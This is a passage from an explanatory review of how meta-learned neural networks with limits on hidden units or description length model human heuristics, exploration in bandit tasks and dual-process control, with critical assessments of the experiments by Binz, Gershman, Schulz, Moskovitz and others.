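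A subject does not necessarily have limited resources just because its behaviour can be described with few variables. In the monkeys' task, one option paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%. The Bayesian model for this task keeps only one variable, the probability that option A is currently the better one. If that probability is 0.5 and a choice of A brings no reward, it falls to 0.3, before a small correction for the chance that the options have swapped. A rewarded choice of B has the same effect. The monkeys' behaviour took two variables to describe, so by this measure it was more complex than the Bayesian model's.

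The small networks are also easy to examine. In the one-unit network fitted to a monkey, unrewarded choices moved the preference toward indifference, whereas the Bayesian model would have moved it toward the other option. The two-unit network kept something like a separate value for each option, and the value of an unrewarded option drifted toward that of the other. Existing models lacked this rule. When Ji-An and colleagues added it to a standard one, that model predicted choices almost as well as the two-unit network.

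The number of units has a different meaning in each kind of model. In the theory of learning to infer, it is an assumed limit that is supposed to cause the errors, so a larger network with the same training should make fewer of them. Limiting the units in a fitted network serves to give a compact description of behaviour. A larger fitted network would reproduce the errors just as accurately, because they are part of what it learns to predict.

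Ji-An and colleagues also trained a network to maximise reward in the two-stage task, without fitting it to any subject's choices. It behaved much like the one-variable Bayesian model and unlike the animals that had performed the task. Radmard (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, found a similar difference in brain activity. Networks trained to reproduce the full pattern of responses in a cognitive task, including errors, correctly predicted several features of macaque recordings that networks trained for optimal performance did not. Fitting behaviour directly is therefore often the better way to learn what a subject is doing. It does not explain why the subject does it, because a network fitted to a wasteful strategy looks no different from one fitted to the best strategy available to a limited mind.

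## Limiting description length: when people use simple decision rules

In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) penalized the number of bits needed to store a network's weights, rather than removing hidden units, which limits both storage and computation. They used this method, which they call *bounded meta-learned inference*, to study how people decide which of two options is better. People sometimes weigh everything they know about both options, and sometimes use a heuristic, such as looking at the most important feature and ignoring the rest. Binz and colleagues wanted to derive both the heuristics and the conditions for using them from the task and a limit on storage.

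### The cost of a network weight in bits

In ordinary meta-learning, training looks for a single value for each network weight. In bounded meta-learned inference it looks for a normal distribution, and the network draws the weight from that distribution when it runs. If the network performs well with a wide distribution, it doesn't need to store the weight precisely. Training minimises

average log loss per task + β × KL(q, p)

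where q is the distribution over all the network's weights, p is a prior that the modeller chooses before training, and β is the penalty weight. The first term adds up the log loss over the trials of a task, then averages over tasks and over draws from q. With β at zero, nothing limits the network and the method reduces to ordinary meta-learning. Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, had already combined meta-learning with an objective of this kind to study learning from rewards.

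The KL divergence in this formula is the network's description length. In *Principles of Human Learning*, Binz (2021) explains why with the *bits-back argument*, in which a sender transmits some data and a model of the data to a receiver. They agreed beforehand on the prior, and therefore on a code that uses few bits for probable values. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training has found a distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The sender draws a value from the trained distribution and transmits it to the nearest thousandth, which takes about 12.0 bits on average.

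To make this draw, the sender can replace coin tosses with about 8.7 bits from any random-looking string, such as part of another message it also wants to transmit. Once the receiver has decoded the data, it can run the same training algorithm, reconstruct the distribution, and work out which bits produced the value. Because the receiver recovers these bits, they count as transmitted, and the weight adds only 12.0 − 8.7 = 3.3 bits to the description length. Rounding to the nearest millionth would add about ten bits to both numbers and leave the difference unchanged.

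For a weight with mean m and standard deviation s, and a standard normal prior, the difference is

KL = −ln s + (m² + s² − 1)/2 nats.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.81 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Halving a small standard deviation adds about one bit because it doubles the precision. A weight that keeps its prior distribution adds no bits, but it is pure noise, so the network cannot use it to store anything.

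The penalty weight β sets how much each extra nat of description length must reduce the expected log loss on a task. If β is 0.01, the reduction must be at least 0.01 nats. We can interpret β by imagining a sender who transmits the outcomes of n tasks. The sender would transmit the network once and the prediction errors for each task, so dividing the total message length by n gives the formula above with β = 1/n. A β of 0.01 would therefore suit a learner that expects to use its algorithm on 100 tasks, and a learner that expects more tasks could use a longer algorithm.

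Binz and colleagues used a prior that strongly favours weights near zero, instead of the standard normal prior. Under this prior, the penalty for a weight depends only on its noise relative to its size, so a weight of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same penalty as a weight of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, use the same technique to keep one of two networks simple, so that it handles habits while the other overrides it when necessary. They point out that a weight carries less information as its noise increases. If the network still works when a weight is very noisy, it can do without that weight, and a heavily penalized network ends up with few working connections.

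All the networks in the study of heuristics had 128 hidden units and about 52,000 weights, whatever the value of β. It is reasonably clear that they could have done better without the penalty. In his dissertation, Binz compared unpenalized networks with an exact Bayesian learner on a similar problem. The networks matched the Bayesian learner with two input features, came very close with four, and fell noticeably short with eight.

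### Two rules for choosing a winner

On each trial, the learner saw two aliens with four numerical features each, predicted which would win a sports competition, and then found out which one did. After ten trials, a new task began in which the same features could matter to a different degree or in the opposite direction. The cover story was meant to keep people from guessing what the features meant.

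For each task, a computer drew four *feature weights* from a standard normal distribution. These describe how much each feature contributed to winning and are not the weights of the network. An alien's performance was the sum of its features, each multiplied by its feature weight, plus random noise, and the alien with the higher performance won. The features were partly correlated, and the researchers set the noise so that an ideal observer would pick the winner 85% of the time by the tenth trial.

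After each trial, the network takes in the differences between the two aliens' features along with the result. It outputs an estimate of each feature weight and a standard deviation for that estimate, then uses these to compute the probability that either alien will win the next contest. It could in principle represent any weighting of the features, including two that psychologists had studied for decades:

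- The *single-cue rule* uses one feature, which is the most important one if the learner knows the ranking and otherwise the one that has predicted best so far. It is a version of take-the-best, a heuristic that goes through the features in order of importance until one of them favours an option.
- The *equal-weighting rule* adds up the differences on all the features and treats them as equally important.

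Suppose higher values always help, and alien A beats alien B by 1 on the most important feature but trails by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 on the other three. The single-cue rule favours A. The differences add up to −0.6, so equal weighting favours B. If the true feature weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the weighted sum of the differences is 0.88 and A is the better choice. If they are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the sum is −0.34 and B is better. Neither rule is always right, but both are easier to learn than the full weighting because each has only one number to estimate from feedback instead of four.

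To find out which rule a network had arrived at, Binz and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For d feature weights, with their signs removed, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ).

If all four weights are equal, every difference is zero, so G is zero. If only one weight is nonzero, G is 6/8, or 0.75, the highest possible value with four features. The weights 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.43. Four weights drawn at random, as in these tasks, typically give about 0.3.

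### Rules that emerge from training

Binz and colleagues trained separate networks for three environments. In one, the features always appeared in order of importance, although a high value could be good or bad. In another, the order was random but high values always helped. In the third, the networks had no information about the features' ranking or whether high values were good or bad. The networks could learn the available information only through training, which ran for a million steps with 32 tasks each.

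| What the environment reveals | Network with β = 0.01 | Network without a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | One feature (G close to its maximum) | Leans toward one feature at first, then often combines several |
| Directions | Equal weights (G close to 0) | Leans toward equal weights at first, then becomes more unequal |
| Neither | Weighted combinations (G covers the whole range) | Weighted combinations (G covers the whole range) |

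A comparison of predictions confirmed the pattern. The penalized network's predictions were much closer to those of the single-cue rule when the ranking of the cues was known, and much closer to those of equal weighting when the cues' directions were known. When neither was known, the network's predictions were about equally far from those of both rules.

The unpenalized networks were adapted to the same environments but did not converge on either rule. According to this model, then, a heuristic that fits the environment well is the best strategy for the whole task only if the learner also has to limit storage.

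The average feature weights suggest why each kind of information favours a different rule. When the features appear in order, their weights have average sizes of about 1.46, 0.91, 0.55 and 0.26. The network still has to learn from feedback whether each feature helps or hurts, and the connections needed to learn this are most useful for the first feature. When all directions are positive, every feature has the same average weight, about 0.80. A network can then start with four equal weights, and further bits would only let it learn how the features differ. With neither kind of information, the average weight is zero for every feature, so no fixed weighting does better than guessing and the network has to learn more from the feedback.

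Bounded meta-learned inference improves on earlier explanations of heuristics because it produces both rules based on one reason and equal weighting from the same objective, and the modeller only has to change the training tasks. Binz and colleagues note that theories that build strategies from elementary computations, including the one Lieder and colleagues applied to gambles, readily produce rules based on one reason but have trouble with equal weighting. Bayesian theories have the opposite difficulty.

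### Three experiments with aliens

The researchers then tested students at the University of Marburg in each environment. Each student completed 30 tasks of ten trials and had a chance to win a €10 voucher by choosing correctly more than two thirds of the time. In the first experiment, the researchers told students that the features were arranged from top to bottom by how well they predicted the winner. In the second, they told students that higher values always made an alien more likely to win. In the third, which used only two features, they gave students neither piece of information.

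| Experiment | People | Features | Correct choices | Model that best described most people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known ranking | 28 | 4 | 68% | Single cue (23 of 28) |
| Known directions | 24 | 4 | 74% | Equal weighting (24 of 24) |
| Neither | 27 | 2 | 72% | Bounded meta-learned inference (22 of 27) |

All three results agree with the simulations. The first is the most surprising given earlier research. Psychologists had found people relying on a single reason mainly when information took money or effort to obtain, or when they had to retrieve it from memory. When people could see all the features without payment or effort, as in this experiment, most studies found that they combined several. The second result has a closer precedent. In 2009, Newell and colleagues found that people in a related task switched to equal weights after learning the directions.

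For the first two experiments, the researchers initially left the bounded model out of the comparison because its predictions are largely the same as the expected rule's. When they included it, the bounded model explained the pooled data better than either rule. In the ranking experiment, it did better than the single-cue rule for 12 people. Their fitted values of β were lower than the other participants', which suggests that they used more than one feature. In the direction experiment, the bounded model did better than equal weighting for 20 of the 24 participants, almost entirely because of the first trial of each task. The equal-weighting rule has to learn from feedback whether its one weight is positive or negative, so its first choice is a guess. People knew from the instructions that high values were good, and they chose well from the start.

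Participants improved within tasks but not from one task to the next, and their strategies did not change over the experiment. Binz and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that people had acquired their learning algorithm before the experiment. We would also expect these results if participants chose a strategy when they read the instructions and kept to it.

### The change to two features

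The third experiment originally had four features, like the others. But without the ranking or the directions, the 23 participants chose correctly only 57% of the time, and just 14 did reliably better than chance. The researchers moved this version to an appendix and ran the simpler version with new participants.

In the published analysis, the bounded model best described 9 of the 23 people. Equal weighting was best for 6; guessing, the ideal observer and a network without memory for 2 each; and two other models for 1 each. In Binz's dissertation, the bounded model was best for 15 people in the same experiment, guessing for 6 and equal weighting for none. The classification evidently depends on details of the analysis when so many people perform close to chance. These details mattered much less in the ranking experiment, where 22 people were assigned to the single-cue rule in the dissertation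 and 23 in the article.

The evidence that people combine features when they know neither the ranking nor the directions therefore comes mostly from a task that was also easier because it had two features instead of four. A person who can manage a weighted combination of two features may not manage one of four. Using two features in all three experiments would have made the comparison stricter. It would also have been a harder test for the theory, since the two rules and the full weighting give the same answer more often when there are fewer features.

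In the two-feature experiment, the bounded model did better than the ideal observer for most people. To find out why, Binz and colleagues looked at the answers to questions they had asked after each task, about whether a high value on each feature was good or bad and which feature mattered more. The bounded model was overwhelmingly better at predicting people's judgments of direction, but the two models did not differ substantially on importance. However, we can't tell from the count of 22 how many people needed a penalty, because Binz and colleagues fitted β separately to each participant and zero was one of the seven values they tried.

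### Faster choices and shorter descriptions

In each experiment, people with a higher fitted β, and therefore a shorter description length, tended to respond faster. The rank correlation between β and response time was −0.42 in the ranking experiment and −0.36 in the direction experiment. The correlation for the third experiment is printed as positive 0.37, but this must be a misprint for −0.37, because the test statistic is negative (z = −2.54) and the text describes faster choices at higher β.

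The researchers did not use response times to fit the model, so a consistent relationship across three groups is encouraging. But the penalty applies to storing the algorithm, while response time reflects the effort of running it. A network with fewer working connections needs fewer multiplications, so an algorithm that takes less storage may also take less effort to run, but the objective does not reward speed. Careless responding could also produce the correlation. Someone who often pressed a button without thinking would respond quickly, and a heavily penalized network would describe those choices well because its predictions are close to guessing.

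### Information that the ideal observer did not use

The comparison to the ideal observer has a larger problem. In all three experiments, the ideal observer's prior for each feature weight was the original standard normal distribution, which included no information about the features' ranking or directions. In the first two experiments, the researchers had told participants one or the other. Binz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this makes their model "slightly less ideal than a true ideal observer".

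"Slightly" understates the problem in the direction experiment, where the model's ideal observer doesn't use the known feature directions. An observer that knew them would expect every feature weight to be positive and, before any feedback, would expect all the weights to be the same size, so it would choose by equal weights on the first trial of every task. It would depart from equal weighting only as feedback accumulated, and ten noisy results may not be enough to move it far. Some of equal weighting's advantage over the ideal observer may therefore come from leaving the directions out of that observer. The unpenalized network is a fairer benchmark because it learned from its training tasks that all directions were positive. Its early choices did resemble equal weighting, and only its later choices clearly reflected a different strategy.

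The ranking experiment is better evidence for a limit. An observer that knew the ranking would give the first feature the most weight on average, but it would still use the second, whose average size is more than 60% as large. People mostly ignored the second feature, and they chose correctly less often than even the ideal observer that did not know the ranking. A lack of information cannot explain their lower accuracy, because they had more information than that observer.

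The instructions are another possible explanation. Telling people that the top feature is the best predictor comes close to recommending that they use it, and telling them that high numbers are always good encourages them to add the numbers up. People might follow these hints because they trust the experimenter or want to finish quickly, even if training on many tasks has not given them a compact learning algorithm. The experimenters could reduce this problem by leaving the information out and letting participants discover the ranking or the directions over many tasks, as the networks did.

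### Heuristics as very strong priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, explain the same rules without appealing to limited computation. They started from the puzzling "less is more" finding that simple heuristics sometimes predict new cases better than linear regression, which estimates a separate weight for every feature. Gigerenzer and others concluded that ignoring information can be an advantage in itself. Parpart and colleagues argue that it never is, provided the learner combines the information with the right prior. Regression overfits small samples because it has effectively no prior, and a heuristic avoids this because the sample hardly affects it.

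Their derivation of equal weighting assumes that the learner knows the directions. The prior for each feature weight is then the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, and its width, η, sets the prior's strength. As η shrinks, the range of values the prior allows becomes too narrow for the data to distinguish among them. The posterior then has almost the same shape as the prior, and since the prior is the same for every feature, the weights become equal. The posterior estimates also shrink toward zero, but this doesn't affect a choice between two options, which depends only on the ratios of the weights.

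Suppose that the weights estimated from the data alone are 2 for one feature and 0.5 for another, and that the estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 1. The posterior means are then as follows.

| Width of the prior (η) | First weight | Second weight | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.081 | 1.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0.0080 | 1.01 |

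Even the weakest prior in the table halves the ratio of 4 that the data alone would give. Knowing that the second weight is positive rules out the lower part of its range and raises its estimate. In the last row, the learner uses nearly equal weights, although it has applied Bayes' theorem to all the data.

Parpart and colleagues tried priors of many strengths on 20 real datasets that researchers had used to compare heuristics with regression. A prior of medium strength predicted best in all 20, whatever the size of the training sample. In these tests, regression that was given the directions also did better than equal weighting. Equal weighting did better only when both methods had to estimate the directions from the data, which gave regression more opportunities to go wrong.

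The single-cue rule was harder to derive, because when the direction of each feature's effect is known, a prior that usually sets many weights to exactly zero also leads to equal weights as it gets stronger. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* therefore introduces a second model, which makes a separate prediction for each feature and increasingly ignores correlations between features as its prior gets stronger. Adding a decision rule that picks the most extreme prediction reproduces take-the-best, and replacing that rule with a majority vote reproduces equal weighting. The modeller thus chooses which heuristic the model produces, whereas in bounded meta-learned inference the choice depends on the environment, which is an advantage if the aim is to predict when people will use each heuristic.

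The result may also depend on the prior that Binz and colleagues chose for the network's weights. This prior favours removing connections, and a network that ignores one feature can drop all 384 weights that carry it into the hidden units. The single-cue rule might therefore have a shorter description than it would under a different prior, such as the standard normal one in the bit example. They used the same prior in all their simulations, so the simulations do not show how much of the result depends on it.

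The two accounts agree about an unlimited learner. Parpart and colleagues show that it should use all the information, and the unpenalized networks did go beyond the simple rules. The accounts differ in how they explain people's choices. Parpart and colleagues say the brain may use heuristics because the better intermediate models are too hard to compute, but they also suggest that heuristics may fit people's choices only because they closely resemble a more sophisticated strategy. If so, what looks like equal weighting might be Bayesian inference with a strong prior that suits a world where features rarely differ much in importance. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes much of human learning to adaptation to realistic tasks.

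The experiments with aliens can't easily distinguish a strong prior from a limit on storage, because ten trials are too few to overcome such a prior, but longer tasks might. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2022) uses the heuristic as the prior for a regression model, which stays close to the heuristic when data are scarce and departs from it as they accumulate. The researchers suggest that novices may become experts in a similar way. If people have a strong but finite prior, their weights should gradually become unequal over, say, 200 trials with the same aliens. If their stored algorithm cannot represent differences between features, the weights should stay equal however long the task is.

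Another test would be to give people a second task to do at the same time. Limited resources would give them a reason to switch to a simpler rule, whereas a strong prior provides no obvious reason to. Binz and colleagues propose this experiment for their own task and cite a similar one by Bröder and Schiffer, who asked people to choose between options whose features they had to remember. Bröder and Schiffer classified 72% of participants as using take-the-best under a high memory load, compared with 56% without it. This result favours some limit on computation over a strong prior alone. But a memory load interferes with running a strategy, not with storing the algorithm that produced it, so the result supports a different limit from the one that β represents.

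## Description length and human exploration

In the experiments with aliens, participants found out who had won regardless of which alien they picked. Someone choosing between two slot machines, however, learns only about the one they play. They therefore have to choose between *exploitation*, playing the machine that looks best so far, and *exploration*, trying the other to learn more about it. Psychologists study this choice with bandit tasks.

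The best policy depends on how many plays remain. On the last play, information has no further use, so the player should choose the machine with the higher expected payoff. Earlier, a less familiar machine may be worth trying even if its expected payoff is lower, because the player can stay with it if it turns out to be better. To calculate exactly when to try it, the player would have to consider every possible sequence of choices and payoffs, and how each payoff would change later choices. If two machines either pay or don't, each play has four possible combinations of choice and payoff, so ten plays have about a million possible sequences. With four machines and 100 plays, there are about 10⁹⁰. Mathematicians have found exact solutions for only a few special cases.

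### Three simple strategies

Suppose a player estimates the average payoff of machine A at 6 and that of machine B at 5, with some uncertainty about both. Three simple strategies use these beliefs differently:

- *Noisy value-following* (also called Boltzmann exploration) favours the machine with the higher estimate but adds a fixed amount of randomness.
- An *uncertainty bonus* raises each machine's estimate in proportion to the player's uncertainty about it. Algorithms of this kind are called upper confidence bound algorithms.
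- *Thompson sampling* draws a random value from the player's beliefs about each machine and plays the machine with the higher draw.

A formula that Samuel Gershman proposed, which *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* sets out, covers all three:

probability of playing A = Φ(w₁V + w₂R + w₃V/T)

V is the estimate for A minus the estimate for B. R is the standard deviation of the player's beliefs about A minus the standard deviation for B, and T is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.84. Value-following uses only the first term, and the uncertainty bonus uses the first two. Thompson sampling uses only the third, with a weight of exactly 1. The table shows the probability of playing A when all the weights in use are 1.

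| Uncertainty about A and B | Value-following | Uncertainty bonus | Thompson sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The bonus can make the player prefer B because it is less familiar, which psychologists call *directed exploration*. With two machines, Thompson sampling only makes choices more random as uncertainty grows, which is a form of *random exploration*. It always favours the machine with the higher estimate, but *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this is not always true with three or more machines.

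Gershman found that people combine directed and random exploration, but the formula does not explain why they use one mixture and not another.

### Capping the description length

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that each mixture is the best use of a limited amount of storage. They started with RL², a form of meta-learning that trains a recurrent network to earn rewards instead of predicting observations. Their version, *resource-rational RL²*, trains the network to

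maximise the expected total reward on a task, subject to KL(q, p) ≤ C.

As in bounded meta-learned inference, KL(q, p) is the network's description length, and C is its cap in nats. During training, the algorithm raises the penalty weight β when the description length is above C and lowers β when it is below. A cap imposes the same kind of trade-off as a fixed penalty, but the researchers can choose the description length directly.

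They trained networks with 128 hidden units and caps from 1 to 10,000 nats, then fitted Gershman's formula to the networks' choices.

| Cap in nats | Main strategy | Minor influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | Value-following with a lot of noise | – |
| 100 to 1,000 | Thompson sampling, increasingly | Value-following |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Thompson sampling, still increasingly | Uncertainty bonus |

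This order makes sense because value-following needs only an average payoff for each machine, while the other strategies also need a measure of uncertainty. But the formula describes the networks' choices, not how the networks make them. A network's choices can become more random when it has little information, even if it doesn't draw samples from any beliefs.

### Forty-four people and twenty pairs of machines

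Binz and Schulz compared the networks with data from Gershman's experiment, in which 44 people each played 20 pairs of machines, ten times per pair. They scored each model with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which combines how badly the model fits with a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower is better. Resource-rational RL² had a BIC of 5,563. The best rival, Gershman's formula with all three weights free, had a BIC of 6,159. Resource-rational RL² also best described 32 of the 44 people.

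This is strong statistical evidence, though the difference per choice is small. If the totals are sums over participants, the typical probability of a person's actual choice was about 0.75 under resource-rational RL² and 0.73 under the formula.

The comparison also gave the networks an advantage. According to Binz and Schulz's appendix, the network models included a parameter for choices made at random, such as slips of the finger, and the rival models did not. This could matter a lot in Gershman's task, because the machines' average payoffs differed widely and individual payoffs varied much less, so one play of each machine usually revealed which was better. After that, unless its weights are small, the formula gives the worse machine a very low probability of being chosen, and a few slips can badly damage the formula's fit. Other researchers have added such a parameter to the standard strategies,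 as in *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, and the same could be done here.

A network without a cap is a fairer comparison because it also had the random-choice parameter. It fitted worse than the capped networks, so the cap contributed to their better fit. But a lower cap also makes a network's choices noisier, so some of the improvement may come from describing the noise in people's choices more flexibly.

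### Brain damage and the Iowa Gambling Task

A better test of the theory would be to change people's resources and see whether their behaviour changes as predicted. People can't use an algorithm with fewer bits on request, so Binz and Schulz looked for existing studies in which participants' resources might differ. They began with a 1994 study by Bechara and colleagues of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that is important for decisions.

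In the Iowa Gambling Task, a participant makes 100 choices among four decks of cards. Every card from the two high-risk decks pays 100 points, but some also carry penalties, which average 125 points per card. Cards from the two low-risk decks pay 50 points and have penalties that average 25. The high-risk decks therefore lose an average of 25 points per card, and the low-risk decks gain 25. Healthy people gradually learn to prefer the low-risk decks, but the patients continued to choose the high-risk ones and did worse than someone choosing at random.

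Networks with a high cap mostly chose the low-risk decks, and those with a sufficiently low cap mostly chose the high-risk ones. Binz and Schulz explain that the gain from a deck is the same every time and thus easy to learn, while penalties are irregular, so a network with few bits learns the gains and neglects the penalties. This explanation is appealing because it accounts for below-chance performance, which noise alone would not produce.

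It depends heavily on the training tasks, though. Participants played only one version of the task, but training a network requires many, so the researchers had to invent a task distribution. They drew each deck's gain and average penalty independently, both between 0 and 150 points. A player who always chose the deck with the largest gain would earn about 45 points per card in these tasks, whereas random choice would earn nothing on average. Ignoring penalties therefore works well in training, but it fails in the Iowa task because the decks with larger gains also have larger penalties. If the training tasks had usually paired large gains with large penalties, a network with few bits might have learned to avoid large gains.

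The patients' behaviour also has other explanations. In the original task, one high-risk deck looks good at first because its rare but very large penalties come fairly late. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that people with this kind of damage have trouble reversing what they have learned, which could explain why they keep choosing the deck. The networks' version of the task can't test this explanation properly, because it shuffles the cards within each block of ten.

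### Exploration between the ages of 12 and 28

To study a case in which resources might increase, Binz and Schulz used data from *Charting the expansion of strategic exploratory behavior during adolescence*. Somerville, Sasse and colleagues had collected the data from 147 people aged 12 to 28 to study how exploration develops. Each person played 160 pairs of machines. The experimenters chose the first four plays of each pair, and the participant then made either one or six free choices.

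The analysis used only the first free choice. If the participant had seen one payoff from one machine and three from the other, choosing the less familiar machine counted as directed exploration. If they had seen two payoffs from each, choosing the machine with the lower average counted as random exploration. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that information is useful only to someone with further choices to make. The researchers therefore called exploration *strategic* to the extent that people did more of it with six choices left than with one. This comparison also controls for any general liking for unfamiliar machines.

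Strategic directed exploration increased with age, while strategic random exploration stayed the same. Networks trained on the same tasks, with description length capped at 100 to 10,000 nats, showed the same pattern as their description length increased. This is better evidence than the Iowa result because the researchers did not have to invent a task distribution and the theory could easily have failed. A greater description length might have made both kinds of exploration more strategic, or neither.

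The match is only qualitative. Description length affected strategic directed exploration about half as much as age did. Binz and Schulz suspected that people had expected noisier payoffs than the experiment used, so they retrained the networks with 50% more noise. The effect grew but remained too small. People also explored randomly more often overall than the networks did. Binz and Schulz think a random-choice parameter would correct this difference.

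### Whether age or a lesion can stand for bits

There is some reason to think that older participants had more cognitive resources. *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* describes the ages from 10 to 13 as a time when cognitive flexibility and similar abilities develop substantially. But many other things change between ages 12 and 28. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, a study of 82 people, found that directed exploration was related to how much people discount future rewards. Directed exploration gives up some reward now for the chance of more later, so a change in patience might produce the same pattern without any change in storage.

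The simulations varied the networks' capacity but trained them all on the same number of tasks. Age changes both capacity and experience, since adults have had more practice. Robert Wilson, who worked on the human study, suggested in Medical Xpress' *Research says teens, young adults explore differently* (2017) that the maturing prefrontal cortex might be responsible for the age difference in exploration, but added that "we have no direct evidence for that in this paper".

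Younger people's exploration may also have advantages suited to their age. *The structure and development of explore-exploit decision making* (2024) found that younger participants were less strategic than adults but more exploratory and flexible. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* suggests that choosing more randomly early in life helps people try many options before settling on the best.

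A lesion is an even less convincing substitute for a lower cap. Resource-rational RL² trains a separate network for each cap, so even the smallest learns to use its few bits well. The patients had learned to make decisions with an intact brain and then lost part of it. Unless they had relearned a great deal since, we would not expect the remaining part to be the best learner of its size. A closer simulation would train a large network and then damage it. It is also unclear which resource the patients had lost. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that damage to the amygdala, the striatum or another part of the prefrontal cortex also leads to poor performance. A general loss of capacity could explain this, but so could several different impairments that lower the same score.

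### A default policy and the cost of overriding it

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues did simulate damage to a trained system. In the model that Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, apply to human behaviour, two recurrent networks of the same size receive the same information. The *control network* chooses the actions. The *default network* learns to predict those choices, but has to do so with a short description length. Training maximises

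expected reward − α × KL(control policy, default policy) − β × description length of the default network.

A *policy* here is the set of probabilities a network gives to the possible actions. The α term penalises departures from the default, and the β term penalises the amount of storage the default needs. The default network therefore learns simple behaviour that is usually right, and the control network overrides it when the extra reward exceeds the α penalty.

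In the Stroop task, for example, people see a colour word printed in coloured ink and must either read the word or name the ink colour. They are slowest to name the ink when the word names a different colour, because reading is so well practised. The simulation used two words, two colours and two instructions, and the instruction was to read the word in 80% of training trials. The preprint by Moskovitz and colleagues describes the simulation in more detail.

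A default network that used only the word would be right on all the reading trials and half of the ink-naming trials, or 90% of all trials. One that used only the ink would be right on 60%. Using the word is therefore the best single rule to store, and the trained default network did ignore both the ink and the instruction.

We can also estimate the penalty for overriding the default. Suppose the default network gives the word's answer a probability of 0.9, and the control network always gives the right answer. When the ink matches the word, the KL divergence between the networks is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. When they differ, it is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats. With α at 0.1, as in the simulations, the penalty for overriding the default is 0.23 units of reward. A correct answer earns 1 unit, so overriding the default is worthwhile.

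The simulated agent was also slowest on these trials. The penalty for departing from the default lowers the control network's confidence in its answer, so the network takes more steps to reach the response threshold. When the agent could choose between blocks of trials, it preferred those with fewer conflicts between word and ink, as people do.

In a navigation task, the agent was instructed to go to one of two places, and the same place was the goal in 90% of training episodes. The complete agent could reach either, but after the researchers removed the control network, it always went to the more frequent goal, whatever the instruction. Patients with prefrontal damage make a similar mistake when they set out for a new destination and end up at a familiar one. This simulation is a better model of a lesion than a network trained with a low cap, although Moskovitz and colleagues do not claim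 that either network corresponds to a particular brain region.

The model also reproduces some findings about habits. Animals are slow to give up an action that has earned rewards for a long time when it no longer affects their rewards. In the model, the default network gradually learns to predict a rewarded action, and the control network is then penalized for doing anything else. This effect grows stronger with longer training.

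Results were less clear in a version of the two-stage task. In this task, a simple learner repeats whatever action came before a reward, while a more sophisticated one also considers whether the action led to its usual state. Under "carefully-chosen" settings, the default network behaved like the simple learner and the control network like the sophisticated one. Under most settings, the networks showed mixtures of the two patterns, and either pattern could appear in either network. People and animals also show mixtures, but the model does not explain much about them because it can produce almost any mixture.

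Moskovitz and colleagues also applied the model to the choice between aliens, with the features in order of importance. Like the students and the penalized network of Binz, Gershman and colleagues, it relied on a single feature. When the researchers lowered the penalty for departing from the default, the agent used more features, while the default network still used one. This could explain why people rely less on a single reason when the payoffs make it worthwhile to consider more. A network with only a storage penalty cannot switch between a simple and a complex rule, because it stores just one algorithm.

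The comparisons with people and animals are nearly all qualitative. The researchers checked whether effects went in the right direction but did not fit the model to individual choices. They built the model with two separate networks and penalized only one of them for the information it stored. The simulations therefore show what such a division would do, but not that it would develop by itself.

Moskovitz and colleagues argue that compressing the default helps an agent learn new tasks, because a short description retains what earlier tasks had in common. They do not assume a fixed limit on resources, and their model does not penalise the control network's storage, so it does not describe a mind that is short of space. In one simulation, agents practised finding half of the locations in a set of rooms and then had to find the other half. Agents with a storage penalty found the shortest routes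 sooner than otherwise identical agents without one. Binz and Schulz likewise suggest that a short description length may be an advantage as well as a biological necessity. If they are right, people might use simple strategies even when they have room to store more complicated ones.

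## How the variety of training tasks sets a learner's complexity

The number of hidden units and the cap on description length limit how complex a learner a network can become. Even when these limits are high, a network can become a simple learner, because training adds complexity only where this improves performance on the training tasks. For example, the networks that chose between aliens learned different rules under the same penalty, depending on what the environment revealed about the features. If a simple network behaves like people, its simplicity may come from its training tasks rather than from limited resources.

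### When it is better not to learn

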